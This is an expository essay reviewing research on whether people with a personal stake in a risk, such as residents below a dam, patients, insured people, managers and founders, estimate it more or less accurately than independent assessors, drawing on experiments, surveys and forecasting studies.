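People who expect to justify an estimate to others also have a stake in it, even if no money is involved. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychological research on this accountability in 1999 and concluded that it improves thinking only under particular conditions. People who know what their audience believes tend to move towards that view, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments in their own defence. People are most self-critical when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience that wants an accurate answer and whose views they do not know.

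It also matters whether people have to justify how they reached an estimate or only how things turned out. An inspector accountable for the process has to explain, for example, why he gave little weight to a seepage reading, while one accountable for the result only has to answer for whether the dam stood. Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability for the process is more likely to encourage careful thought, and that accountability for the result can make people defend their earlier decisions.

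Holding assessors accountable for their process rather than the outcome makes even more sense for rare disasters, because a dam will probably stand even if the inspector greatly underestimated the risk of failure. But this requires reviewers who can tell whether the reasoning is good, not just whether the records are thorough.

### The threat of a shock or a loss

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) tested how well people recognise patterns on a screen when they have reason to fear the correct answer. They ran five experiments with 1,714 participants in total. In the first, participants saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and said whether it leaned left or right. They knew beforehand which direction was dangerous. If the patch leaned that way, they had a one in three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds, whatever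 they answered. They could also win money for accuracy.

She therefore had a stake in both the event and the accuracy of her answer. Since her answer could not prevent the shock, her best strategy was to identify the pattern as well as she could. The only benefit of persuading herself that the pattern was safe was a calmer wait.

The later experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money and used different tasks. In one, participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether a screen of 100 dots had more blue or more red ones. Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking as the percentage of safe patterns that people identified correctly minus the percentage of dangerous patterns they identified correctly.

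| Threat | Task | Participants | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | One flashed pattern | 60 | 4 |
| Loss of £0.10 or £5 | One flashed pattern | 221 | 17 |
| Loss of £1 | Eight patterns in a row | 426 | 4 |
| Loss of £1 | Blue and red dots | 407 | 8 |
| Loss of £0.50 | One flashed pattern | 300 | 14 |
| Missing a gain of £0.50 | One flashed pattern | 300 | −5 |

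Across participants in the first four experiments, accuracy averaged 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for dangerous ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the threat removed almost a third of the advantage over guessing. The bias was smaller in probability estimates, with participants in the shock experiment giving the dangerous pattern an average probability of 48.6% when the true figure was 50%.

Two of the experiments with losses also included rounds in which participants could not lose anything. In those rounds they resembled independent assessors, because they had the same task and the same reward for accuracy but no stake in the event. Their accuracy was between their accuracy on safe patterns and on dangerous patterns when they could lose. In the dot experiment, it was almost the same as the average of the two, so the threat of loss hardly reduced the total number of correct answers, but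 it made people miss more dangers and raise fewer false alarms.

Counting correct answers can therefore hide the bias or even give it a higher score. If only one pattern in 50 were dangerous and the accuracy rates stayed the same, a wishful thinker would be right 77.9% of the time. An equally perceptive but unbiased person would be right about 74% of the time on both kinds of pattern, and so would appear worse. But for people who live below a dam, missing a real danger is usually much worse than a false alarm.

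Wishful thinking was stronger when the evidence was ambiguous. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest, and only the 8-point gap was statistically significant. All of the first four experiments, including this one, found larger gaps for harder patterns.

The size of the stakes mattered much less. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made participants more anxious but increased wishful thinking by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Making the reward for accuracy 20 to 200 times larger did not reduce wishful thinking in any of the three experiments with flashed patterns, although people took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder. This is evidence against models like Brunnermeier and Parker's, in which people distort their beliefs less when mistakes have worse consequences.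 Engelmann and colleagues suggest that self-deception may be largely automatic, limited only by the clarity of the evidence.

A larger reward did seem to help some participants in the dot experiment, where they could get better evidence by counting. It reduced wishful thinking among the 38% who said they sometimes counted. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias. But that group had only 36 people, and participants chose whether to count, so the counters may have differed from the others to begin with. Across all participants, the higher reward did not significantly reduce wishful thinking.

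In the first four experiments, suffering a shock or loss in one round also had no effect on wishful thinking in later rounds. This is a limited test of Taleb's claim that people who never feel their mistakes never learn from them, because the shock was not a penalty for a wrong answer and participants could not have avoided it by judging better.

### Why other experiments missed the effect

Earlier laboratory studies often found no wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues report that Barron (2021) found no tendency to give good news more weight than bad when people judged their chances of winning money, and that Coutts (2019) found wishful thinking in one task out of three. Most of these studies offered people gains, so Engelmann and colleagues used their fifth experiment to compare gains with losses.

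One group started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever the bad pattern appeared. The other started with nothing and gained £0.50 whenever the good pattern appeared. Over 32 rounds, both groups could expect to end up with £8, so only the description differed. People facing losses showed wishful thinking of about 14 points, while those facing gains leaned slightly towards the disappointing answer.

Engelmann and colleagues think that losses cause more anxiety than gains do, and participants did report feeling more anxious about losses. They also consider hedging, since someone who hopes for a gain can insure against missing it by naming the disappointing pattern. Consistent with this, the pessimism was small and not statistically significant among people who described themselves as risk-seeking. The answers may therefore hide some wishful thinking about gains.

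Hedging cannot explain the results for losses, because it would have led people to name the dangerous pattern more often, not the safe one. If some of them did hedge, the true bias was larger than the measured bias.

Sports fans are optimistic outside the laboratory too. Simmons and Massey (2012) found that offering football fans up to $50 for accuracy did not correct their excessive optimism about their own team. But fans choose their team and may follow it through commentators who favor it, so the optimism need not come from wanting it to win. The form of the question may also matter, since a 2007 meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl found that people tend to predict the outcomes they want, but found no such effect on the probabilities they state.

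### How far the results apply to matters of life and death

Experimenters cannot threaten participants with death, so applying these results to a dam collapse means extrapolating far beyond the stakes tested. Even extrapolating from one task to another is uncertain. Engelmann and colleagues warn that their effect sizes are unlikely to predict the effect in any particular application, since the gap varied from 4 to 17 points across their own experiments.

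Some features of real disasters should make wishful thinking worse. The evidence about a rare disaster is usually ambiguous, like the hardest patterns, and the wait lasts years instead of seconds. The volunteers in the shock experiment may also have been calmer than most people, because the invitation mentioned shocks. Strong pressure can also impair performance. Camerer and Hogarth mention that professional basketball players make a smaller share of their free throws in the playoffs than in the regular season.

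Other features should make exposed people more accurate than the experiments suggest. Engelmann's participants could do nothing about the threat, whereas a resident below a dam can move away, which gives her a reason to learn the truth. Engelmann and colleagues leave open whether a chance to prevent the harm would reduce wishful thinking. This is perhaps the most important gap in the evidence, because many people exposed to serious risks can do something about them.

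Experiments also rarely last more than a few hours. Camerer and Hogarth point out that people build up useful skills over days or years, and think incentives play an important part in this. Someone whose life depends on a dam might spend ten years learning how dams fail, and an experiment on flashed patterns could not detect that benefit.

But the lessons people learn from experience can be narrow. In an experiment by Kagel and Levin, bidders in repeated three-person auctions gradually learned to bid less and so mostly avoided the winner's curse. When the number of bidders rose to six, they raised their bids, though the greater danger of overpaying meant they should have bid even less.

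## Do people know their own risks better than doctors, insurers and flood maps do?

Long-running surveys can test what people learn about their risks from years of living with a weak heart or an insecure job. Interviewers ask people how likely a harm is and check later whether it happened. Much of this evidence comes from the Health and Retirement Study, which has followed Americans over 50 and their spouses since 1992. Its respondents are estimating harms they would suffer themselves, and they have little reason to distort their answers because no premium or treatment depends on what they say.

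These surveys can show whether people's answers are right on average and whether those answers improve predictions based on age, sex, health or occupation.

### Adverse selection

Insurers worry about customers who know their own risks better than the insurer does. Suppose a company sells cover that pays $10,000 to anyone who loses their job. Half the applicants have a 2% chance of losing it and half have a 10% chance, but the company cannot tell them apart. It would need to charge everyone $600 to break even. The safer workers expect to get back only $200 on average, and may refuse to pay more than $300. If they stay away, the remaining customers cost the company an average of $1,000 each, and the price has to rise. Economists call this adverse selection, and with many levels of risk it can continue until nobody buys.

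The theory can be tested without relying on anyone's stated beliefs. If it is right, people with more cover should claim more often than others who face the same terms. But they may also claim more because being insured leads them to take less care or make more use of a service that the insurer pays for, which economists call moral hazard.

Studies of life insurance have mostly failed to find adverse selection, in which people who know they are at high risk buy more insurance. Philipson and Cawley (1999), in *An Empirical Examination of Information Barriers to Trade in Insurance*, reported several findings that were hard to reconcile with it and conjectured that sellers may know the risk better than buyers. That is plausible for the risk of dying at a given age, because insurers have records of a great many deaths, while customers can't learn this risk from their own experience. A later study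 of people who had just bought policies did find adverse selection, but only in some of its analyses.

### Moving to a nursing home

In 1995, interviewers asked people with an average age of 78 how likely they were to move to a nursing home within five years. Their average answer was 18%, and 16% of them moved to one in that time, according to Finkelstein and McGarry's *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information* (2006).

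Finkelstein and McGarry then obtained the model many insurers used to predict nursing-home use and applied it to the same 5,072 people. The model used age, sex, memory problems and difficulty with everyday tasks.

| Predictions used | Change in actual entry when a person's own estimate is 10 points higher | Change when the insurers' prediction is 10 points higher | Fit (pseudo-R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
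| Person's own | 0.9 points | | 0.005 |
| Insurers' | | 4.0 points | 0.097 |
| Both | 0.4 points | 4.0 points | 0.099 |

A prediction no better than giving everybody the same chance would score zero in the last column. The insurers' model predicted much better than people's own estimates, which added very little to it. That small improvement was statistically significant, and nearly all of it remained when Finkelstein and McGarry controlled for more than 35 details of health and medical history that insurers ask about.

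People who gave higher estimates were more likely to have bought insurance, as the theory predicts. Yet insured people did not enter nursing homes more often than uninsured people with the same predicted risk. Finkelstein and McGarry suggest that customers who buy insurance because they expect to need care are offset by others who buy it because they are cautious or wealthy. People who wear seat belts and get preventive health checks were more likely to have insurance and less likely to enter a nursing home. A market can therefore pass the standard test, which checks whether insured people turn out to be higher risk, even when some customers know more than the insurer.

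*Private Information and Insurance Rejections* (Hendren, 2013) offers a different explanation, that insurers refuse to cover the people who know the most about their own risks. American long-term care insurers turn away anyone who has had a stroke, needs help with tasks such as dressing, or is over 80. Hendren used the rules that insurers give their agents to sort respondents into those who could buy a policy and those whom insurers would reject. He left the many people he could not classify out of both groups.

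| Harm | Group | Average stated chance | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a nursing home within 5 years | Insurable | 11% | 5% |
| | Rejected | 17% | 23% |
| Health limiting work within about 10 years | Insurable | 28% | 12% |
| | Rejected | 39% | 44% |
| Dying before a set age, 10 to 15 years away | Insurable | 37% | 27% |
| | Rejected | 56% | 57% |

The healthier group overstated its risk in all three cases, by about double for nursing homes and disability. The rejected group's estimates were close for death and too low for the other two. An overall average that looks accurate, like the 18% and 16% above, may therefore combine overestimates by the healthy with underestimates by the sick.

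The pattern may come from careless answers rather than from sick people deceiving themselves. Many respondents answer 0, 50 or 100, and careless answers pull the average towards the middle. For example, someone whose true risk is 5% can guess 40 points too high but at most 5 points too low.

The rejected group's answers helped to predict who would suffer each harm even after Hendren allowed for everything that insurers use to set prices. He could not detect any such private information among insurable people. They may still have had some, particularly about disability, for which the insurable group gave only 763 answers. The insurable sample for nursing homes was much larger, at about 9,000 answers. Insurers also seem to recognise when customers know something they don't, because they stop selling nursing-home cover to healthy people at around 80, the age at which those people's answers became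 informative.

Hendren's explanation is that healthy people are much alike, while illness varies in ways that are hard to see from outside. A woman who has had a stroke may know whether her children would look after her, whether she will keep up her exercises and how much she would hate to leave home. An insurer can't easily find out or verify any of this. But much of it is knowledge of her family and her own future choices rather than a better medical forecast. Someone living below a dam has no such advantage, because her choices don't affect whether the dam breaks.

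### Losing a job

Workers have limited control over whether they are laid off. In *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance* (Hendren, 2017), workers on average put their chance of losing their job within 12 months at 15.7%, but only 3.1% lost it involuntarily. The data cover 26,640 interviews, mostly with workers in their fifties and early sixties.

Although these workers overstated their risk fivefold, their answers still helped predict job loss. Workers who answered zero lost their jobs 1.9% of the time, and the rate rose steadily with the stated chance. Among workers with similar pay, occupation, industry and length of service, Hendren found that an answer 10 percentage points higher went with a risk about 0.8 points higher. At that rate, a worker who says 50% has a true risk of roughly 6%.

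Hendren's summary figures also allow a rough comparison by Brier score, where lower is better. The workers' raw answers would score about 0.10, while an outsider who gave every worker the base rate of 3.1% would score 0.03. If the outsider then used the workers' answers, scaled down to remove the exaggeration, that score would improve by only 1% or 2%, so by this measure the answers add a little information.

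That small amount is enough to make job-loss insurance unprofitable, because the workers who know they are likely to lose their jobs are the ones who would buy it. Hendren estimates that workers would pay about 60% more than their expected claims for this cover. To make up for this adverse selection, an insurer would have to charge at least 70% more, and probably over 300% more. One American company began selling such a policy in 2008 and stopped in 2009.

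Workers and their families also act on what they know. When a worker put the chance of losing their job above 50%, a spouse who had not been working was more likely to take a job. In a separate survey, households spent 2.7% less on food one to two years before a period of unemployment, while the earner was still employed. This suggests the survey answers are more than idle guesses, though Hendren treats them as noisy measures of belief. He leaves open whether the 15.7% reflects real pessimism or just the difficulty of expressing a small chance as a number.

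### Living to 75

The same survey asks people how likely they are to live to 75, and researchers have drawn seemingly opposite conclusions from the answers. *Longevity Expectations and Death* (Smith, Taylor and Sloan, 2001) found that expectations predicted deaths "reasonably well" and that people lowered them after a serious illness or when they became less able to do everyday things. *Who Can Predict Their Own Demise?* (Bago d'Uva, Erdogan-Ciftci and colleagues, 2017) found that the predictions were poor, with larger errors than if every respondent had said 50%, and that a table of death rates by age and sex was more accurate.

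The two results are compatible. People who gave themselves a better chance of reaching 75 did tend to live longer, so their answers were informative. But many answers were so inaccurate that someone who wanted a usable probability would have done better to use the table instead. Combining the answers with the table would be better still if the answers contained information that the table lacked, as Hendren's results for sick people suggest they do.

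On average, people underestimated their chance of reaching 75 by almost 9 percentage points, whereas wishful thinking would lead them to overestimate it. Women were more pessimistic than men. The insurable people in Hendren's data similarly overstated their chance of dying by about 9 points. Few people can find the prospect of an early death comforting, so either respondents are misinformed about how long people live, or something other than desire lowers their estimates.

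### Patients with failing hearts

People with a serious illness can learn more about their risk from their own bodies, but they also have more reason to hope. In an early comparison, Allen and co-authors (2008) asked 122 heart-failure patients how long they expected to live. According to the review *How long do patients with chronic disease expect to live?*, the median answer was 13 years, compared with 10 from a prognostic model based on their medical records. The patients' estimates were closer to predictions based on age and sex alone, as if they had not taken their heart disease into account. Their estimates were also not significantly related to the model's, so the patients at highest risk according to the model did not seem to know it.

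A newer study, *Understanding of Prognosis and Estimation of Mortality in Ambulatory Patients* (Cascino, Herron and colleagues, 2026), found no such optimism on average among 296 Americans with heart failure who had enrolled at specialist centres in 2015 and 2016. Patients estimated how long they would live, assuming they could not have a transplant or a mechanical pump. Their median estimate was 7.0 years, and the model's was 8.2. For the typical patient, the two estimates were equal.

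Many patients' estimates were much further from the model's than that average suggests. A third of patients expected to live at least one and a half times as long as the model predicted, and 29% expected to live less than half as long. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was only 0.18.

Within two years, 41 patients died. Each extra year of life that the model predicted was associated with a 14% lower death rate. An extra year in a patient's own estimate was associated with no difference, with a confidence interval from 4% lower to 3% higher. This is the clearest case in this section of an outsider's model helping to predict an outcome when researchers could detect no predictive value in the exposed people's own estimates.

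The study is a limited test because its two-year follow-up is short compared with estimates of seven or ten years. Sixty patients also stopped counting towards the result once they received a transplant or pump. Many of them would otherwise have died, and some may have judged their danger correctly. The model's estimates could also be wrong, so agreement with them doesn't show that patients were accurate.

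Cascino and colleagues also found that patients who felt well tended to be overoptimistic, as did those with worse scores on a second medical risk measure. Depressed patients were less overoptimistic. Patients seem to have judged their future by how they felt, although someone with a badly damaged heart can feel fairly well on a good day.

Of the optimistic patients, 20% died, compared with 9% of the pessimists. But the researchers defined optimism as the patient's estimate divided by the model's, so patients with a short predicted survival were more likely to count as optimists. The difference in deaths was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other risk factors. Optimists were also about as likely as pessimists to receive a transplant or pump, although the researchers had suspected that hope leads people to put off treatment.

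### Doctors who know the patient

Patients in several studies were more optimistic than their doctors. *How long do patients with chronic disease expect to live?* reports that patients with heart failure or chronic lung disease often disagreed with their clinicians about whether the patient would survive two years. Their agreement scored 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. But the doctors in such comparisons may also be too optimistic.

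In a 2000 study, Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont asked 343 doctors how long they expected 468 dying patients to live. The doctors had referred the patients to hospices in Chicago, and gave their estimates to the researchers, not the patients. Half of the patients died within 24 days. Only 20% of the predictions were within a third of the actual survival time, while 63% were too long and 17% too short. On average, the doctors overestimated survival by a factor of about five.

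The doctors' errors grew with the length of the relationship. A doctor who had known the patient for years had more private information, which should have improved the estimate if knowledge were all that mattered. But that doctor presumably also cared more about the patient, and attachment is the most likely explanation for the larger errors. The study could not assign doctors to patients at random, though, and familiar doctors may have seen a different mix of cases. Experienced doctors did somewhat better than others, so treating many patients seems to improve a doctor's estimates in a way that knowing one patient for years does not.

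These doctors had no financial stake and their own lives were not at risk, so they would pass the usual tests of independence. Yet they erred in the direction one would expect from the patient's own family. Christakis and Lamont recommended that doctors who want an accurate prognosis ask a colleague who doesn't know the patient.

### Flood maps

Official flood maps in the United States mark the zone where engineers estimate at least a 1% chance of a flood each year, or at least a 26% chance of one or more floods during a 30-year mortgage. Researchers can ask residents what they think the chance is, but few houses flood during a study, so researchers usually have to compare the answers with another estimate instead of with actual floods.

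By that standard many residents are too optimistic. Royal and Walls (2019) found this among households on floodplains in Maryland, and Bakkensen and Barrage found it in coastal Rhode Island. Their paper *Going Underwater?* (2022) also found that people who see less danger on the coast, and value it more, are more likely to live there. Their calculations suggest that coastal homes cost 6% to 13% more than they would if everyone judged the risk correctly.

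Selection should produce these survey answers, because buyers who expect a house to stay dry outbid those who expect it to flood. But wishful thinking among existing owners could produce them too.

Residents learn about flood risk from experience, but they may overreact to a recent flood. Justin Gallagher (2014) followed flood insurance across American communities and found that purchases jumped after a flood, then fell back to their old level over about nine years, even though the rivers had not become safer. In places that had stayed dry but received the same television news, purchases rose by about a third as much. Where engineers have a long record of a river, one more flood should change their estimate of the risk only slightly, and the estimate should not change as people forget the flood.

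The flood maps are also a doubtful standard for judging accuracy. In 2020 the First Street Foundation, a research group that models flood risk, estimated that 14.6 million American properties faced a 1% yearly chance of flooding, compared with 8.7 million inside the official zones. Part of the gap comes from heavy rain, which the official maps largely leave out. Someone whose cellar floods in every thunderstorm may know her house is in danger even though the map shows it as safe. A good outside assessor would ask her about the cellar but would probably not adopt her estimate of the chance of a major flood.

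### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

The best-known case of exposed people knowing better than official scientists is that of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the fells, where sheep ate it with the grass. In June the government banned farmers from moving or slaughtering the affected sheep. Scientists expected the contamination to fall quickly and officials said the ban would last three weeks, but the last British restrictions didn't end until 2012.

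Brian Wynne, a sociologist who interviewed the farmers, traced the mistake to the soil. The scientists had relied on what they knew of clay, which locks caesium away, but in the acid, peaty soil of the fells, plants could still take up the caesium and the sheep kept eating it. The farmers had not predicted this either, but they knew more about sheep and hill farming. When scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test a mineral that might absorb the caesium, farmers warned that animals used to open hillside would lose condition in pens. The scientists later abandoned the experiment. Officials advised farmers to keep the flocks in the less contaminated valleys, although the farms needed the valley grass for winter.

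The farmers knew how sheep behave and what a farm can afford, and the scientists lost by not asking them. But this knowledge did not include a more accurate estimate of the radiation. Some farmers also suspected that the nearby Sellafield nuclear site had contaminated the fells long before Chernobyl. They were partly right, since researchers who later measured the caesium attributed about half of it to sources other than Chernobyl, including Sellafield and nuclear weapons tests.

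Such stories are also subject to a selection effect. Sociologists and journalists retell the Cumbrian case because the locals turned out to be right, while cases in which locals were wrong rarely become well known. To know how often local alarm is justified, we need a list of cases chosen without regard to their outcomes.

Residents who notice many cancer cases among their neighbours sometimes suspect a local cause and ask health officials to investigate a possible cancer cluster. Goodman and colleagues (2012) reviewed 428 such investigations in the United States, covering about 20 years and 567 suspected excesses of particular cancers. Investigators confirmed an excess in 72 cases, or 13%, and found a clear cause in only one investigation. They may have missed some real hazards, because in a small town even a doubled cancer rate can be hard to distinguish from chance. Residents face the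 same difficulty, usually with less data.

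## Do managers and owners forecast their own ventures better than outsiders?

Managers usually have much better data about their business than residents have about a nearby hazard, and they can often influence how the business performs. They also have money, jobs and reputations at stake. Because companies report earnings every few months, researchers can check managers' forecasts against actual results far more often than they can check estimates of flood or dam failure risk.

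### Managers and analysts

Many companies publish forecasts of their own earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares), and outside analysts who advise investors forecast the same figure. Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012), in *Do Managers Always Know Better?*, compared the two groups' forecasts of annual earnings and found that neither was always more accurate. Analysts were more accurate when a company's earnings moved with economy-wide factors such as national output or energy costs. Managers were more accurate when earnings depended on decisions that outsiders could not easily anticipate, such as when the company had unusually large stocks of unsold goods, had spare capacity or was making a loss. A company with too much unsold stock might cut production or sell at a discount, and its managers know which they intend to do.

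Managers and analysts forecast about equally well for companies that moved with their industry, even though analysts have a reputation as industry specialists. Managers seem to recognise analysts' knowledge of the economy. According to *Analyst Forecasts, Managerial Learning, and Corporate Investment*, companies' investment follows analysts' forecasts more closely when the companies are more exposed to the business cycle and energy prices.

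In *A Temporal Analysis of Expectation Management*, Liu and Zhang (2019) examined 38,744 quarterly forecasts by managers at 3,677 companies. When managers announced in 1995 that earnings would be lower than analysts expected, the managers' figure was more accurate than an analyst's earlier forecast 72% of the time. By 2014 that had fallen to 51%, although the managers were forecasting later and so had fresher information.

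Liu and Zhang found that the managers' forecasts had become more pessimistic. Share prices tend to fall when a company earns less than analysts expect, so managers benefit from low expectations. In 1995, 5.5% of forecasts lowered analysts' expectations enough that an otherwise disappointing result met or beat them, and by 2014, 20% did. The share of analysts who moved towards the managers' forecast rose from 28% to 64%. Some may have done so knowingly, to please managers whose business their employers wanted. But managers' forecasts of higher earnings became more accurate relative to analysts' over the same period. The growing pessimism looks like strategic reporting rather than wishful thinking, since it made the managers' own prospects look worse.

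Managers also have an unusual advantage in these comparisons because they can influence both the analysts' forecasts and the reported earnings (Bradshaw et al., 2010). A manager who has forecast $1.00 a share and is heading for $0.98 may be able to postpone some spending or choose a more generous accounting estimate. This may help explain why earlier studies commonly found managers at least as accurate as analysts who forecast after them and could have copied their figure, a puzzle Trueman describes in *A Theoretical Investigation into the Relative Accuracy of Management and Analyst Earnings Forecasts*.

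An analyst who expects such adjustments may still forecast what the business would have earned without them. *Do Analysts Sacrifice Forecast Accuracy for Informativeness?* argues that this can give investors a better idea of the company's value, even though the forecast is then further from reported earnings. Managers' accuracy on earnings therefore partly reflects their control over the accounts, which would not help them forecast an explosion at one of their plants.

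### The homes of mortgage traders

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors (securitisation). House prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Many people concluded that Wall Street had expected the crash but kept selling for the bonuses.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by using public records to trace the personal property deals of 400 mid-level managers in the mortgage securities industry. The managers, chosen from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in early 2006, traded these securities and were largely responsible for understanding their prices. They were compared with 400 analysts who worked for similar firms and also received large bonuses, but covered large companies other than housebuilders.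 A second comparison group consisted of 400 lawyers of similar age in the same areas who did not specialise in property.

If the securitisation managers expected a crash, they should have sold homes in 2004–2006, or at least avoided buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones.

| | Securitisation managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced, yearly average per 100 homeowners, 2004–2006 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
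| Second homes bought or moves to a dearer home, yearly average per 100 homeowners, 2004–2006 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Effect of trading on returns, 2000–2010, compared with keeping the original homes | −3.8 points | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |

The securitisation managers sold less and bought more. The gap in purchases was widest in 2005, when they made 12.1 purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. To calculate the returns in the last row, Cheng and colleagues assumed that everyone began 2000 with the homes they owned at the time and enough cash for all their later purchases. After an adjustment for age, trading lowered the securitisation managers' returns by 2.7 percentage points more than it lowered the analysts' returns. The gap with the lawyers was 1.8 points and could easily be due to chance.

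People who sold mortgage securities did about 6 points worse than those who bought them, even though the sellers might have known best how bad the securities were. Employees of the firms whose shares later fell furthest also did worse than employees of the firms that fared best.

This is strong evidence against the view that these managers knew a crash was coming and hid it. Someone deceiving clients might praise the housing market at work, but would have no reason to buy a second home with their own money. The managers also did not pass more of the risk to their lenders, since the typical loan was about 80% of the price in all three groups. They may have bought partly because their incomes had grown, as their average income at the time of purchase rose by about $92,000 between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006. But people who expected a housing crash should also have expected their bonuses to stop.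 During the bust, the managers sold many of the homes they had bought in the boom, which suggests they had overestimated how long their higher incomes would last.

The study does not show whether the managers knew that particular loans were bad. Lawsuits have turned up emails in which traders called their own securities garbage, but a trader could believe that and still expect house prices in general to keep rising. Cheng and colleagues say in their 2013 working paper that if Wall Street helped to relax lending standards, it did so without expecting a wider crash. They could not see whether the managers had hedged their homes with other investments, although such hedges were difficult and expensive. The study's averages also do not rule out that a few managers saw the crash coming.

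It is also unclear why the managers were wrong. Optimists about housing may have been more likely to choose a career in mortgages, or people whose bonuses depended on rising prices may have persuaded themselves that prices would rise. Cheng and colleagues accept that someone who weighed all the available information sensibly might still have missed the bubble. The managers' private information was mostly about mortgages and how to price them, while the danger came from a nationwide fall in house prices. Hutton and colleagues found a similar limit to what company managers know.

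### How wide a range to give

The securitisation study shows what people expected but not how sure they were. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey measured confidence directly in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013). Over ten years, they asked American finance chiefs to forecast a range for the stock market's return over the coming year, with a 10% chance that the return would be below the range and a 10% chance that it would be above. The actual return should have fallen inside 80% of the ranges, but it fell inside only 36% of more than 13,300.

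If the errors were normally distributed around the forecast, the ranges would have had to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain 80% of the outcomes. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return, so the forecasts are not independent, and one crash could make hundreds of ranges wrong together. But the finance chiefs did worst in uncertain periods, when a wide range mattered most.

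Ben-David and colleagues found that finance chiefs who were too sure of their stock market forecasts were similarly overconfident about their own firms' prospects. Their companies also tended to invest and borrow more. Finance chiefs have no private information about the whole market, so their market forecasts do not test what they know about their own companies. The study also had no outsiders answering the same questions, so it cannot show that managers are more overconfident than other people.

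### Founders and inventors

People who start a business often put their savings into it. In a 1988 study by Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg, 81% of 2,994 new American business owners put their chance of success at 70% or higher, and a third said they were certain to succeed. Only 39% gave businesses like theirs odds that high. Some may have been right to think themselves better than their competitors, but most probably weren't, and many new businesses close within a few years.

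A Canadian programme that graded inventions for a small fee allows a comparison between inventors and independent assessors. The economist Thomas Åstebro followed what happened to the inventions. Daniel Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that of 411 inventions with the lowest grade, only five reached the market and none succeeded. Of the inventors who received a clear prediction of failure, 47% carried on, and on average they doubled their losses before giving up. The grades may have caused some of the failures by leading the other inventors to quit, but those who continued gave their ideas a fair chance and still failed, as the assessors had predicted.

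### Deadlines and large projects

Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) studied the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take even when similar tasks have taken longer. They asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students expected to take 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible. They took an average of 56 days, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

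In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues also asked observers to predict when other people would finish a task. The observers drew more on past experience than the people doing the task, but made the opposite error, overestimating how long it would take. In another experiment, asking people to connect their own past experience with their prediction removed the optimism. Most people did not do this unprompted, and they tended to dismiss earlier delays as the result of unusual events.

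A stake in finishing early seems to make people's predictions more optimistic. Buehler, Griffin and Heather MacDonald (1997) found that a financial reason to finish quickly had this effect because it led people to pay more attention to their plans and less to their past delays.

Large construction projects show a similar pattern. Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl (2002) compared the final cost of 258 transport projects with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. Nearly nine in ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. The estimates had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reasoned that honest forecasters should have learned from their mistakes, and concluded that sponsors were lying to get their projects approved.

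Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau (2013) showed that cost overruns will appear even if all the estimates are honest and right on average, because governments are more likely to choose projects that look cheap. The same selection effect occurs when the most optimistic of ten teams is the one that goes ahead. More experience would not remove it unless forecasters corrected for it.

Other critics, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), dispute the size of the overruns. They object that Flyvbjerg starts from an early estimate, after which the design often changes, and that overruns are much smaller when measured from the date the construction contract is signed. Flyvbjerg replies that governments base their decision on the early estimate. His baseline seems right for judging whether the sponsors misled anyone, but an overrun caused by adding two stations is not a forecasting error in the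 usual sense. The sample was also not random, because it included only projects with usable records. Flyvbjerg and colleagues thought this probably made the overruns look too small.

Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference class forecasting, which corrects an estimate using the record of similar projects. Under guidance he helped write for Britain's Department for Transport in 2004, railway planners were to add 40% to their cost estimates for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance.

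The variation in his data gives an idea of how much such a correction could help. For railways, the standard deviation of the overruns was about 38 percentage points. The typical error of the original estimates, measured as the square root of the average squared overrun, was therefore

√(45² + 38²) ≈ 59%

of the estimated cost. Adding 45% to every estimate would have reduced it to 38%. For roads, where the average overrun was smaller, adding 20% would have reduced it only from about 36% to 30%. These figures flatter the method, because they test the correction on the same projects that produced it. The correction also needs the sponsor's own estimate to work on, so it does not replace inside knowledge.

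Even a larger allowance for overruns can leave the estimate for a single project far too low. Planners in Edinburgh estimated that a new tram system would cost £320 million, including their own allowance for overruns. Replacing that allowance with a 57% addition to their basic estimate raised the total to about £400 million, but the city spent more than £770 million on a shorter line.

### Official budget forecasts

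Governments forecast economic growth and their own budgets with access to tax records and spending plans that outsiders lack. They also benefit from optimistic forecasts, which make it easier to promise tax cuts or new spending. Jeffrey Frankel (2011) examined official forecasts from 33 countries. On average, they overstated the budget balance by 0.2% of national income one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead.

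The bias was greater in booms, when governments seemed to assume that the boom would continue. It was also greater in countries subject to the European Union's deficit limits. A government that is penalised for expecting a large deficit has a reason to forecast a small one. Frankel and Jesse Schreger (2013) found that euro-area governments already over the limit were especially likely to predict a rapid improvement that did not happen.

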